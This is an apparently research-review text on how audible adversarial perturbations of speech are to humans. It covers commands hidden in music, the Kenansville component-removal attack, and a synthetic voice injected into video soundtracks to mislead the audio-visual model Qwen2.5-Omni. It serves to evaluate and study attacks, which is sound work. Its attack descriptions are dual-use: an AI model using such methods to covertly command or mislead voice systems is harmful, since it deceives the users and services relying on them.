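Loud speech masks more of a perturbation, but the loud carriers also had a very high SNR, because the same L2 limit applied to every recording. With a limit of 0.1 on the −1 to 1 scale, a one-second perturbation can have an RMS of up to about 26 in 16-bit units. The average sample magnitude in the loud carriers was above 3,160, so their SNR was above 41 dB. In the quiet carriers the average was below 320, at least 20 dB lower. The result for loud carriers is therefore weak evidence about attacks with an SNR of 20 or 30 dB, which are common.

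### What 20 right answers out of 36 can establish

Vadillo and Santana conclude that listeners could not distinguish the altered versions of loud recordings. The result is compatible with guessing, since someone who guessed every time would get 20 or more answers right in 31% of such tests. But it is also compatible with listeners hearing a difference in as many as 44% of the trials, because the confidence interval for the share of correct answers extends to 72%.

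A test of 36 trials is too short to settle whether the listeners could hear the difference. They would have needed 24 right answers to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. If they had heard the difference in one trial out of five and guessed on the rest, they would have reached 24 only about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true score of 55.6% from 50% would require about 500 trials.

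Even these calculations overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat the 36 answers as independent. Only six people gave those answers, and two people heard each set of clips, so one listener with sharp hearing or one unusually noisy clip could shift the score noticeably. However, the listeners reported low confidence in 75% of their answers for loud carriers, which suggests they were mostly guessing.

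The test shows that the carrier affects how often listeners notice a perturbation. The interval for loud carriers doesn't overlap the other two, and a gap of 13 or more correct answers out of 36 is too large to be due to chance. The test also shows that meeting the −32 dB convention doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will go unnoticed, because listeners almost always detected perturbations that met it.

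The journal version, *On the human evaluation of universal audio adversarial perturbations* (2022), increased the number of listeners to 36 and again found the usual measures unreliable. Vadillo did not expect a quick replacement for them, saying in the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021) that different types of audio would probably need different measures.

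### Noise in the music, but no words

Other listening tests have covered attacks that hide a command in music. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma hid "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. DeepSpeech transcribed the phrases correctly every time, even when a loudspeaker played the clips from half a metre away. The perturbations were strong, with SNRs between 0.2 and 13.4 dB.

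For each of the six clips, 25 people took an online survey. They heard the clip three times and learned a little more before each question:

1. After the first hearing, they said whether they had heard anything abnormal.
2. They then learned that the clip contained a voice, and wrote down any words they could hear.
3. Finally, they saw eight phrases and chose the one they thought the clip contained.

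Between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, depending on the clip. They described fuzzy music, birds in the background or a bad Skype connection. Nobody wrote down the hidden phrase. When given a list of eight phrases, 104 of the 150 participants said they couldn't tell which was hidden. Of the 46 who chose one, 6 (13%) were right, close to the 12.5% expected from blind guessing, so the listeners seem to have picked up nothing of the command.

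Yakura and Sakuma call their attack almost unnoticeable, which is true only of the words, as listeners did notice the noise. It is harder to judge how suspicious the noise made them, because the survey had no unaltered clips and some participants might have called the original music fuzzy too. The sample is also too small to rank the six clips, because a share of 40% among 25 people has a margin of error of about ±19 percentage points.

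An earlier attack, CommanderSong (Yuan et al., 2018), gave a similar result. It used songs to carry commands to the recogniser Kaldi. According to Yakura and Sakuma, about 65% of listeners noticed abnormal noise, but only 2.2% realised that the lyrics had changed. Another account of the same listening test says that more than 90% of listeners identified speech, but some of them may have heard only the songs' own lyrics.

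Noise is also the more common complaint when the carrier is speech. In the online test for *SirenAttack*, which altered single spoken commands, 38.5% of participants found the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy.

### Audible but not suspicious

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) give the conflicting account of CommanderSong in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*. They think researchers have been testing for the wrong thing. They studied systems that identify people by voice, such as those banks use for telephone customers. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they argue that an attack has to be plausible, but not indistinguishable from the original. By plausible, they mean that someone who knows what abnormal recordings sound like would still accept it as, say, a customer on a bad line.

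Plausibility is also easier to test than imperceptibility. An experiment can show whether people reject altered recordings more often than genuine ones from the same source, but it cannot show that a sound is imperceptible to everyone, at every volume and through every pair of headphones.

Travers and colleagues recruited 150 people online and kept the 119 who passed their checks. Each participant first heard six examples, each with its expected rating: two genuine recordings, two obvious attacks and two subtler ones. They then rated 30 clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. Several of the attacks could change any sample by up to 0.1, a hundred times the limit the researchers intended for their own attack.

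| Clips | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Genuine recordings chosen at random | 30.0% |
| Noisy genuine recordings | 46.2% |
| Travers and colleagues' own attack, limit of 0.1 | 61.8% |
| Attack that imitates another recording's features, limit of 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Commands hidden in songs | 93.7% |
| Speech with an added pure tone | 94.4% |

Listeners rejected nearly half of the noisy genuine recordings, so a bank that blocked every caller who sounded odd would block many real customers. An ordinary white-box attack with the limit of 0.1 received slightly more "normal" ratings than those recordings, although the participants had heard examples of that attack during training. The songs received far fewer "normal" ratings. A song may go unnoticed in a café but is out of place when a bank expects a customer to speak.

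At the lower limit of 0.001, listeners rated two of the attacks normal almost as often as the cleanest genuine recordings, and at least 13 percentage points more often than the random ones. The comparison with random recordings favors the attacks, because the researchers had chosen carriers without much noise. The test contained only two genuine recordings of each kind, so a different pair could have changed the benchmark considerably.

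Some attackers no longer try to make their changes imperceptible. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) attacks the components that convert speech into tokens for language models, and its altered recordings received an average quality rating of 3.01. The paper compares the noise to that of a café or a street and says the goal is to keep the audio usable. Anyone would hear such noise, but in a recording made outdoors it would give them little reason to suspect an attack.

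### Listening tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests are still small, though some handle the statistics more carefully. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that remove background noise from speech, making them output gibberish. They kept their perturbations at least 12 dB below the computed masking threshold because listeners in earlier tests had often heard masked perturbations. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers compared 12 pairs of five-second clips in an ABX test and averaged 59% correct.

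Listeners scored 59%, but Schwarzer and colleagues could not rule out guessing. Their analysis allowed for chance in the choice of both listeners and clips, and it put the lower bound at 47.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If the 180 answers had been independent, luck would have produced a score of 59% only about 1% of the time, but all 15 people heard the same 12 pairs. The researchers describe the noise as generally imperceptible, which goes further than the data, since 59% corresponds to hearing a difference in 18% of trials. Scores also varied widely between people and between clips, and most listeners may notice the noise in a few clips even when the average score is near 50%.

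*Attacking UTMOS* (2026) tried to change the score that a model of speech quality gives a recording without changing how the recording sounds. Fourteen people rated 80 clips each, and their ratings of the attacked clips differed from those of the originals by far more than chance could explain. The paper concludes that its attacks could not fool the model without some loss of quality.

The attack in *GhostWord* (2026) alters one word in a sentence as a trigger for a recogniser that the attacker has tampered with during training. Twenty people each heard 50 altered sentences and tried to pick the altered word from three candidates, with "none" as a fourth option. They were right 42.4% of the time. The paper calls this only modestly above guessing, but over 1,000 answers it is far above the 25% expected from random choices among the four options. Listeners who heard no change may have guessed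 one of the three words or chosen "none", so they could have heard the change anywhere from about 14% to 42% of the time.

None of these tests varied loudness to see how noticing and attack success rise together. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, did, although their attack was plain speech rather than a calculated perturbation. They added a synthetic voice stating a wrong answer to the soundtracks of videos, then gave the videos to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers questions about sound and pictures. Sixteen people listened at seven volumes and reported whether they noticed the voice and understood it. These are the results at three of those volumes, and with the voice muted:

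| Volume of added voice | People noticed it | People understood every word | Model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

The muted row shows how often the model chose that wrong answer without the voice. At the lowest volume in the table, the voice added less than 4 percentage points to that rate, and people missed it in more than three-quarters of their ratings. (The paper's introduction gives the model's figure as 25.1% instead of 21.9%.) At a volume of 0.25, the voice added 14 points, but most people noticed that somebody was talking, though they rarely caught all the words.

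Chen and Ghadiyaram take the low-volume result as evidence that speech people don't perceive can mislead the model. They may be right, but averages can't prove it. People noticed the voice in 22.7% of ratings, perhaps because some videos had quiet soundtracks, and the extra wrong answers could have come from those same videos. Researchers would have to compare listeners' ratings with the model's answers for each clip and count the clips that fool the model without listeners noticing. Studies that report how often the model is fooled and how often listeners notice as separate rates don't provide that count.

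### Equipment and instructions

Listeners can make out several times as many hidden commands over headphones as over a loudspeaker. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), listeners heard songs with hidden commands and classified each as normal, noisy or containing background speech. Over a loudspeaker, they called 13% normal, 72% noisy and 15% speech, and they could make out only 3.7% of the commands after a second hearing. Over headphones, they made out 22.6%. The loudspeaker test is more realistic for an attack in a shop or a lift, and the headphone test is more realistic for somebody playing a downloaded file.

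Most online studies leave the choice of listening equipment and surroundings to the participants. Schwarzer and colleagues recommended headphones but did not enforce them, and Travers and colleagues say that claims of imperceptibility need a soundproof room and controlled equipment. Poor equipment and background noise usually favour the attacker because they hide faint sounds that a careful listener would otherwise catch. Online tests can also give listeners extra help. Ettenhofer and colleagues used a player that displayed a small waveform of each clip, so participants could in principle have seen noise in the pauses.

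Instructions to listeners bias the results in both directions. People who know that a clip may contain an attack listen for faults and find them even in clean recordings, as the high rejection rates for genuine speech suggest. *GhostPrefix* (2026) instead told 20 participants that they would hear normal recordings of everyday sounds, mixed its attack sounds with traffic, alarms and door knocks, and asked how natural and how unusual each one seemed. Participants who trust that description have a reason to excuse odd noises. Someone using a voice assistant at home has received no such instructions and is probably not listening for noise at all.

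## When does a distorted word sound slightly mispronounced, and when barely recognisable?

Listeners who notice a perturbation can usually still recognise the words. But some distortions make a word sound mispronounced, turn it into a different word, or make it unrecognisable as speech.

### Grades of damage

The damage that a listener hears falls roughly into six grades:

| Grade | What the listener hears | What the listener writes down |
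|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The word as recorded | The right word |
| Faint noise | The word with some hiss or crackle | The right word |
| Said oddly | The word with a strange vowel or consonant | Usually the right word |
| Another word | A clear word that nobody said | The wrong word |
| Barely recognisable | Speech, but mostly guesswork | A guess, or loose syllables |
| Not speech | Noise | Nothing, or a description of the noise |

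Distorted versions of one phrase can be recognisable to some listeners and unintelligible to others. Vaidya and colleagues deliberately mangled the command "OK Google", and the appendix to their 2015 study lists what listeners wrote. Some recognised the command. Others wrote "copy google", "okay cocoa", "people hall" or "cookies for all". Several typed strings of syllables such as "ho he ho ha", one described the sound of someone breathing, and one wrote "inaudible". The listeners may not all have heard the same version, so differences between the recordings could explain part of the variety.

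Asking people to write down what they hear does not separate the top three grades. Someone who hears "Goggle" and realises what the speaker meant will write "Google". A perfect transcript therefore shows that the listener understood the word, but not how odd it sounded.

### Counting the wrong phonemes

Below those top grades, researchers need a way to tell a near miss from a complete failure. Word error rate is too coarse, since "cool" and "elephant" are equally wrong as answers to "Google". Phoneme edit distance is finer. It is the smallest number of phonemes that one would have to replace, delete or insert to turn what was said into what the listener heard. Dividing by the number of phonemes in the original makes phrases of different lengths comparable:

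normalised distance = (replacements + deletions + insertions) / phonemes in the original

Vaidya and colleagues looked up the phonemes in a pronouncing dictionary, which gives "okay google" as OW K EY G UW G AH L. (OW is the vowel of "go", EY of "say" and UW of "too", and AH is the weak vowel before the final L.) One listener wrote "okay cool cool". The best match between the two is:

| Said | OW | K | EY | G | UW | – | G | AH | L |
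|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard | OW | K | EY | K | UW | L | K | UW | L |
| Edit | | | | replace | | insert | replace | replace | |

That makes 4 edits, and 4 divided by 8 is 0.5. The listener who wrote "people hall" was much further away:

| Said | OW | K | EY | G | UW | G | AH | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard | P | IY | P | AH | L | HH | AO | L |
| Edit | replace | replace | replace | replace | replace | replace | replace | |

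Only the last phoneme matches, so the distance is 7 edits for eight phonemes, or 0.875. A blank answer scores 1, because all eight phonemes are missing. A long wrong guess can score above 1, since every extra phoneme counts as an insertion. A high score can therefore come from someone who heard nothing or from someone who confidently heard a different sentence.

The median score for the mangled "OK Google" was 1, whereas more than 95% of listeners transcribed the unmangled version perfectly. (Vaidya and colleagues equate a score of 1 with two phonemes and say that the phrase has two phonemes, but it has two words and eight phonemes.) But about half of the people who heard an unmangled command beginning "send text to" wrote "syntax" or something like it. Without clean recordings for comparison, a researcher would have blamed those errors on the distortion.

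The distance also gives every replacement the same weight. Replacing G with K, which differs from it mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate, counts the same as replacing G with S. "Copy google", which keeps the company's name, is 4 edits from "okay google", and so is "okay cool cool", which keeps the greeting.

### Why people tolerate a damaged phoneme

People can fail to notice that a whole phoneme is missing. In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), Warren cut 120 milliseconds from a recorded sentence, removing the first "s" of "legislatures" and the edges of the neighbouring sounds, which might have helped listeners identify the "s". He filled the gap with a cough, told 20 students that they would hear one, and asked them to mark its position on a printed copy of the sentence and say whether it had completely replaced any sounds.

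Nineteen students said that no speech sound was missing, and the twentieth named the wrong sound. None placed the cough correctly. The typical error was five phonemes, and half the students put the cough outside the word. A 1,000 Hz tone worked as well as a cough, with all 20 listeners in a second group reporting an intact sentence. Colleagues who knew about the cut still heard the "s" as clearly as the sounds that were present.

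The cough peaked 6 dB above the speech, so as a perturbation it would have a relative peak level of about +6 dB, some 38 dB over the conventional limit of −32 dB. Yet it did almost no harm to the word: listeners noticed the cough but still heard every phoneme.

Listeners restore a missing sound as one that makes sense in context. Only an "s" fits into "legi_latures", but several sounds can come before "ite". Warren describes an unpublished experiment in which his colleague Sherman put a cough before "ite". People clearly heard "bite" or "fight" when the rest of the sentence was about snarling dogs. Warren and Obusek, in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations* (1971), found that listeners use words after the gap as well as before it.

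A silent gap hides a missing phoneme less well than a cough does. Warren's listeners noticed the silence and could say where it was, and Warren and Obusek found restoration less frequent with silent gaps. Warren's explanation is that outside noises often interrupt speech, whereas a silence normally comes from the speaker and carries information. An added sound also explains why the phoneme is missing, if the sound is loud enough and has the right frequencies to have masked it.

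The same applies to missing frequencies. Riener, Warren and Bashford (1994) report in *Spectral restoration of speech by noise* that filling deleted regions of the speech spectrum with noise can make speech easier to understand. An attack that deletes parts of the spectrum might therefore leave speech more intelligible if it also added noise, even though the total perturbation would be larger.

A wrong phoneme is a harder case than a missing one because the ear has clear evidence for a sound that doesn't fit. People still miss many of these errors in running speech, and the rate depends on which sound changes. *Perceptibility of phonetic features in fluent speech* gives these detection rates for deliberate mispronunciations at the start of a word:

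| Change | Example | Listeners who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing of a fricative (a hissing consonant) | "voice" to "foice" | about 38% |
| Voicing of a stop (a consonant that briefly blocks the air) | "boy" to "poy" | about 70% |
| Place in the mouth where the speaker forms a stop, before a stressed vowel | "baby" to "daby" | 80% to 90% |

Changing both the voicing and the place, as in "taby", was no easier to notice than changing the place alone. In one-syllable words, listeners noticed errors about twice as often at the start as at the end. Every change in the table has a phoneme edit distance of 1, yet listeners miss one of them most of the time and usually notice another. A perturbation that weakened the final consonants of words would probably sound less odd than one that altered the opening stops.

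### From a slip to a failure

Because people can repair small errors, recognition doesn't fall in a straight line as distortion grows. It stays high, drops steeply, then levels off near zero, which on a graph looks like a reversed S. A common formula for such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e^((D − D₅₀)/s))

where P is the share of words that listeners recognise, D is the distortion, D₅₀ is the distortion at which they recognise half of the words, and s sets how gradual the fall is.

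A simple calculation explains the shape. Suppose a listener hears each of the eight phonemes in "okay google" correctly with the same probability, independently of the others. A listener who knows no English would need to hear all eight correctly, but one who knows the phrase might recognise it from any six.

| Chance of hearing each phoneme | All eight correct | At least six correct |
|---|---|---|
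| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 43% | 96% |
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 70% | 6% | 55% |
| 60% | 2% | 32% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 14% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 1% |

In the last column, the first 10-point loss of phonemes lowers recognition by 4 points, and the third lowers it by 25. Real phonemes aren't independent or equally important, but the calculation explains how a word can stay recognisable through a fair amount of distortion and then quickly become unrecognisable. It also explains why familiar words stay recognisable through more distortion. Vaidya and colleagues' listeners guessed "facebook.com" from mangled speech more often than "xkcd.com", a much less popular website.

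The S shape also arises when people differ in where they stop hearing the word. Each person may switch suddenly at a particular level of distortion, but averaging many switches at different levels gives a smooth curve. A well-known example is a 2018 recording of the word "laurel", which about half of listeners heard as "yanny". Chandra, Kabaghe and Valiant (2021) report in *Beyond Laurel/Yanny* that almost everyone can hear both. Slowing the clip or weakening certain frequencies switches a person from confidently hearing one word to confidently hearing the other, and only the switching point varies between people.

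Chandra and colleagues looked for more such words. They trained a network to compress recordings of single words into a small set of numbers, and used it to pick 200 synthetic clips that seemed likely to change character when slowed down. They then played the clips at 90%, 75% and 60% of normal speed to 574 native English speakers in the United States, who wrote down the word they heard and how confident they were. Eleven of the 200 clips gave convincing results. After further tests that also included "laurel" and other words, they sorted the answers into groups of similar-sounding words:

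| Word played | Group of answers | 90% speed | 75% speed | 60% speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laurel | "laurel", "moral", "floral" | 86% | 64% | 19% |
| | "manly", "merry", "alley" | 0% | 3% | 35% |
| claimed | "claimed", "climbed" | 58% | 34% | 11% |
| | "framed", "friend", "find" | 33% | 52% | 43% |
| bologna | "bologna", "baloney" | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| | "morning", "good morning" | 3% | 28% | 77% |
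| frank | "frank", "flank" | 72% | 96% | 43% |
| | "strength" | 8% | 0% | 15% |

A word can therefore skip intermediate grades of damage. Listeners can go from hearing "laurel" to hearing "yanny" without a stage where the word is barely recognisable, even though the two words have no phoneme in common and the distance between them is therefore 1, the same as for a blank answer. More distortion also doesn't always make a word harder to recognise. "Frank", for example, was easier to recognise at 75% speed than at 90%.

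After correcting for how they chose the clips, Chandra and colleagues estimate that more than 2% of the 10,000 most common English words can be made to behave like this in at least one of 16 synthetic voices. They call this estimate conservative because they followed up only the most promising clips. They describe the changes of speed as slight, though at 60% speed a word lasts two-thirds longer. Human hearing therefore has unexpected boundaries between unrelated words, but people encounter them far less often than attackers find them in speech recognisers.

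### Kenansville: taking sound away

Most attacks add something to a recording, but Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, removed parts of it. They suspected that recognisers depend on weak parts of the signal that people don't need. They had in mind a dissident evading automatic phone surveillance, so any wrong transcript would count as a success. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed an altered "no evil" as "Kenansville", the name of a small town in Florida.

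Their method splits a recording into components, discards those weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the sound from the rest. They split the recording with either a Fourier transform, which gives components at fixed frequencies, or singular spectrum analysis, which derives components from the recording itself. Each component from singular spectrum analysis can contain several frequencies. The program adjusted the threshold, in at most 15 attempts, to remove as little as possible while still causing an error.

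Abdullah and colleagues measured distortion as mean squared error. For the Fourier version this has a simple meaning, because the perturbation consists of exactly the components that the program discarded:

MSE = (1/N²) Σ |f_k|², summed over the discarded components

Here *N* is the number of samples and f_k is the value of component *k*. The error is the energy of the discarded components, so discarding the weakest ones first keeps the error small.

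The researchers applied this to recordings of the 1,000 most common English words and plotted how many each of five recognisers still transcribed correctly as the error increased. Accuracy fell for every recogniser. It fell faster with singular spectrum analysis, which left each recogniser transcribing half of the words or fewer before the error reached 0.01. The researchers heard no drop in quality at that level when they listened to the recordings. Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech tolerated the least error. Google's recogniser for phone calls tolerated more than its ordinary one, probably because Google had trained it on noisy speech. With either kind of splitting, the attack succeeded on at least 85% of words against every recogniser before the error reached what the researchers took as the limit of human comprehension.

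White noise caused far fewer errors for the amount of distortion it added. Google's recogniser got only 35 of 100 single-word recordings wrong when white noise was added, although the noisy recordings scored 1.06 on an automatic measure of speech quality whose worst score is 1.

In the second set of experiments, the program altered only one phoneme at a time in each sentence. The experiments used 240 recorded sentences from 24 speakers, containing 7,600 phonemes in total. Abdullah and colleagues give the average phoneme length as 31 milliseconds. That seems too short, because a sentence of about 32 phonemes would then last only a second.

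The Fourier version caused errors more often when it altered vowels than when it altered consonants, and it had to remove less to do so. The researchers suggest that recognisers rely too heavily on vowels because these are common and concentrate their energy in a few regular frequency bands. With singular spectrum analysis, though, all phonemes were about equally vulnerable, so the sensitivity of vowels depends partly on how the attacker alters them. In one comparison, the average error for single phonemes was 0.0067, a little over a third of the 0.0181 for speech sent over a 4G phone network, though the paper describes it as an order of magnitude lower.

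Damaging one phoneme often changed the transcription of other words. Abdullah and colleagues discarded half of the components of a single phoneme and compared the transcripts before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts contain the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The average was 0.78 for Google's ordinary recogniser, 0.7 for DeepSpeech 2, 0.4 for the original DeepSpeech and 0.36 for Facebook's Wit. They estimate from this that one bad phoneme makes Wit mistranscribe the next seven words out of ten. The average can't show that, because it would also be 0.36 if about a third of the transcripts were unchanged and the rest shared no words with the originals.

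### A phone codec is a poor limit for comprehension

The claim that recognisers fail while people still understand depends on where human comprehension ends. Abdullah and colleagues assumed this point rather than measuring it. They took the average mean squared error that the GSM codec, the compression method of older mobile networks, introduces into speech, and treated anything above it as "totally incomprehensible to humans". In the same paragraph they call the assumption extremely conservative because phone calls that people understand often exceed this limit, which contradicts the assumption. If the limit is the average error of ordinary calls, many calls that people understand must lie above it.

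The researchers intended the limit to be cautious enough that anything below it would be intelligible. A limit on mean squared error can't guarantee this, because removing a word completely leaves an error equal to the word's own power, which is small if the speaker was quiet. The word in the earlier worked example has an RMS of 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, or 0.061 on the −1 to 1 scale, so replacing it with silence would give an error of 0.0037. If the *Kenansville* recordings were on the −1 to 1 scale, an erased word could count as less distorted than the recordings in which the researchers heard nothing wrong.

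Codecs also alter the waveform, but they mostly preserve what listeners need to understand speech. Speech with deleted components may not be as intelligible as coded speech with the same error. The machines' curves are valid measurements, but the line meant to represent people provides almost no information about them.

### What 61 listeners wrote

A transcription test provides the better evidence about people. Participants took an automated phone call, heard a recorded conversation of about a minute, and wrote down what was said. Nobody told them that some phrases had been altered. Of the 89 people who signed up, 61 remained after the researchers removed unfinished and duplicate attempts.

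Abdullah and colleagues calculated the phoneme edit distance between each answer and the original, and counted an answer as accurate only if the distance was zero. Mean accuracy was 0.98 for unaltered speech and 0.90 for altered speech. The p-value was 0.024, meaning that if the alterations had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 42 such experiments. The researchers had set their significance threshold at 0.01, so they reported no significant difference and concluded that the attack did not impede comprehension.

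The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The difference would have been significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05, and a failure to reach 0.01 is not evidence that the two kinds of speech are equally clear. The measured difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, and an experiment with 61 people and a threshold of 0.01 would miss a real difference of that size more than half the time. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. A table gives 56 of 61 correct for an altered male voice and all 61 for an altered female voice, an average of 96% instead of 90%.

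Still, about nine in ten people transcribed the altered speech with every phoneme correct. The researchers also read the transcripts themselves and judged 11% incorrect. Most of those lacked sentences from the start of the call, and none contained misheard words, so some of the errors may have come from people starting to type late. The alterations probably made the speech somewhat harder to follow but rarely made anyone hear a different word.

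Abdullah and colleagues tested alterations to whole words on listeners, but not alterations to single phonemes. They argue that altering a single phoneme should be less audible, because the brain can fill in one damaged sound. It is also quicker, because there is less audio to process, but it is less reliable. They could make a recogniser fail on any word by altering the whole word, but the recogniser sometimes got a word right even after they had altered one phoneme as much as possible, especially when that phoneme was nearly silent. Warren's experiments make the argument about hearing plausible, since he replaced 120 milliseconds of speech with a cough and listeners still restored the missing sound. But he also found that restoration works best when another sound covers the gap, which this attack does not provide.

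### Tests in which people name the word

Attacks on short voice commands allow a simpler test, in which people hear an altered word and name it. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a small network that recognises commands such as "yes", "no", "up" and "down". They changed only the eight lowest bits of some samples and got the network to output the command they wanted in 87% of attempts. Then 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. The listeners chose the original word for 89%, the attacker's word for 0.6% and something else for 9.4%.

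Listeners chose the attacker's word for only 0.6% of labels, or about 9. About 150 labels were wrong, and if listeners had spread these evenly over the nine other commands, about 17 would have matched the attacker's word by chance. The perturbation pushed the network towards a particular word but did not push listeners towards it.

It is harder to tell whether the noise caused the other errors, because Alzantot and colleagues did not report how well people named the clean clips. *SirenAttack* reports results for both clean and altered clips from the same collection of recordings. Two hundred native English speakers each heard 20 clean and 20 altered commands as often as they liked, and chose from ten words. They named 93.5% of the clean clips correctly and 92% of the altered ones. People evidently mishear some of these short volunteer recordings even without an attack, so the perturbations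 may not have caused much of the 11% error in the earlier test.

*SirenAttack* also reports that listeners never chose the attacker's word. This is a little surprising, because 8% of 4,000 answers were wrong, and about 36 of those would have matched the attacker's word if the errors had been spread evenly over the incorrect options. Mishearings cluster on similar words, such as "go" and "no", which may partly explain why none matched.

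In both studies people named the words nearly as well as one could expect, as they did in Vadillo and Santana's experiment with universal perturbations. But choosing among ten commands is easy, because a listener who catches only the vowel of "left" can rule out most of the alternatives. Someone writing down an unfamiliar name or address has no short list to choose from.

### Which sounds give way

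If recognisers confused phonemes the way people do, their mistakes would sound like slight mispronunciations. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks exploit regular confusions of this kind, such as vowels drifting towards the neutral "uh" at the start of "about" (centralisation) and one consonant replacing another. They made DeepSpeech transcribe recordings of 109 speakers as 16 target phrases, ranging from "yes" to long sentences with many difficult consonants.

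However, they measured how well two other systems could still match the altered recording to its speaker, and they give no counts of which phonemes DeepSpeech confused. When the target was "yes", both systems matched every speaker. With a 19-word target about a wizard, one matched 44% of speakers and the other 72%.

Dar and colleagues attribute the losses partly to fricatives and partly to length, and say that phrases rich in vowels hold up better. This isn't directly comparable with *Kenansville*, where vowels were the weak point, because the two studies measure different things and the sounds here belong to the target phrase, not the recording. Length seems to matter more than fricatives, since a short target made up almost entirely of hissing sounds, "shhh she sees the sea fish", left at least 99% of speakers identifiable. The longer targets also had stronger perturbations, with SNRs as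 low as about 15 dB. Dar and colleagues call the altered recordings imperceptible but tested none of them on listeners.

### A slip for people, another sentence for the machine

The most striking results in *Kenansville* are transcripts of sentences in which the researchers altered one phoneme:

| Recogniser | Sentence spoken | Transcript after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | "The emperor had a mean temper" | "syempre Hanuman Temple" |
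| Google | "then the choreographer must arbitrate" | "Democrat ographer must arbitrate" |
| Wit | "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" | "stop" |
| Wit | "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" | "nope" |

The sentence about masquerades has 31 phonemes, and turning it into "stop" takes 29 edits, a normalised distance of 0.94. That is worse than the distance for "people hall", which a person wrote after hearing a phrase that researchers had distorted throughout. Yet the change to the masquerade sentence affected only one of its 31 phonemes. A listener would most likely have noticed an odd vowel or nothing at all, judging by how easily Warren's listeners coped with a longer gap.

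A distortion that people hear as a slight mispronunciation can therefore make a recogniser output unrelated text. People also give unrelated answers, such as "I'll get your coat" and "I don't need no more" for the mangled "OK Google", but usually only when the distortion is much heavier. "Laurel" is an exception, and Chandra and colleagues had to search for others.

People use the rest of the sentence to work out what a damaged sound must have been. Some recognisers also use context, predicting the next words from those they have already output, so an early mistake can lead to more. Wit's short answers may also reflect what it was built for, since "stop" is a more likely input than a remark about masquerades in a service used mostly for brief commands. Context does help recognisers to some extent. When Abdullah and colleagues compared how DeepSpeech 2 processed original and altered words,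 the early layers differed most. The difference shrank in the later layers, which combine information over time, but it was still large enough to change the transcript.

Recognisers also differ in how badly they fail. The transcript "Democrat ographer must arbitrate" keeps most of the sentence. In *SirenAttack*, commercial services transcribing altered one-word commands sometimes gave a word similar to the attacker's target, such as "alright" for "right", and sometimes a word that resembled neither the original nor the target, such as "phone" for a recording of "down".

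### The missing curve

To compare the distortion levels at which people make small mistakes and machines fail, researchers would have to play both the same words at the same series of distortion levels and score both by phoneme edit distance. Each study described here did part of this. Abdullah and colleagues varied the distortion for five recognisers but tested people on only one set of altered phrases, and didn't report the phrases' mean squared error. In *SirenAttack*, allowing ten times the amplitude raised the success rate from 82% to 90% under the shortest search, but no listener heard that range of levels. Chandra and colleagues tested people at three speeds but didn't test a speech recogniser. Chen and Ghadiyaram's test at seven volumes came closest, but it left the original words undistorted.

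## Can a machine understand speech that people cannot?

A speech recogniser can sometimes process heavily distorted speech that people can't make out. Since 2015, researchers have produced garbled commands that a phone carries out even though most people can't write them down. Here, saying that a machine "understands" speech means only that it outputs the right words or performs the right action.

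### What the recogniser never receives

Recognisers of the 2010s usually reduced each frame to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), the classic features described earlier. Carlini and colleagues set out the calculation for CMU Sphinx, whose frames are 410 samples long (26 milliseconds):

MFCC(x) = C log(B ‖Ax‖²)

The matrix A stands for a Fourier transform and some filtering, which turn the 410 samples into the strengths of 257 frequencies. Squaring the magnitudes discards the phases, which describe how the waves at different frequencies line up in time. B adds up the energy within each of 40 bands, and C reduces the logarithms of those 40 totals to 13 numbers that describe their broad shape. A new frame starts every 160 samples, so Sphinx turns each second's 16,000 samples into about 1,300 numbers.

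Waveforms that sound different can give the same 13 numbers, partly because a clear tone and a hiss spread across a band can give that band the same total energy.

Vaidya and colleagues exploited this by calculating the MFCCs of a spoken command and working backwards to a new waveform. The MFCCs don't determine the missing detail, so the reconstruction fills it with noise. Engineers designed MFCCs to imitate human hearing, so much of the detail they drop probably matters little to people either. The researchers therefore chose settings that discarded more detail than usual, and found by trial and error how much they could discard before Google's recogniser failed.

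### Garbled commands for a phone

The title *Cocaine Noodles* refers to a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for "OK Google". For the experiment, the researchers mangled five commands: the wake phrase "OK Google", two commands to open websites, one to call a number and one to send a text message. They played the mangled versions through loudspeakers about 30 centimetres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 in a fairly quiet room, and every one they had selected worked.

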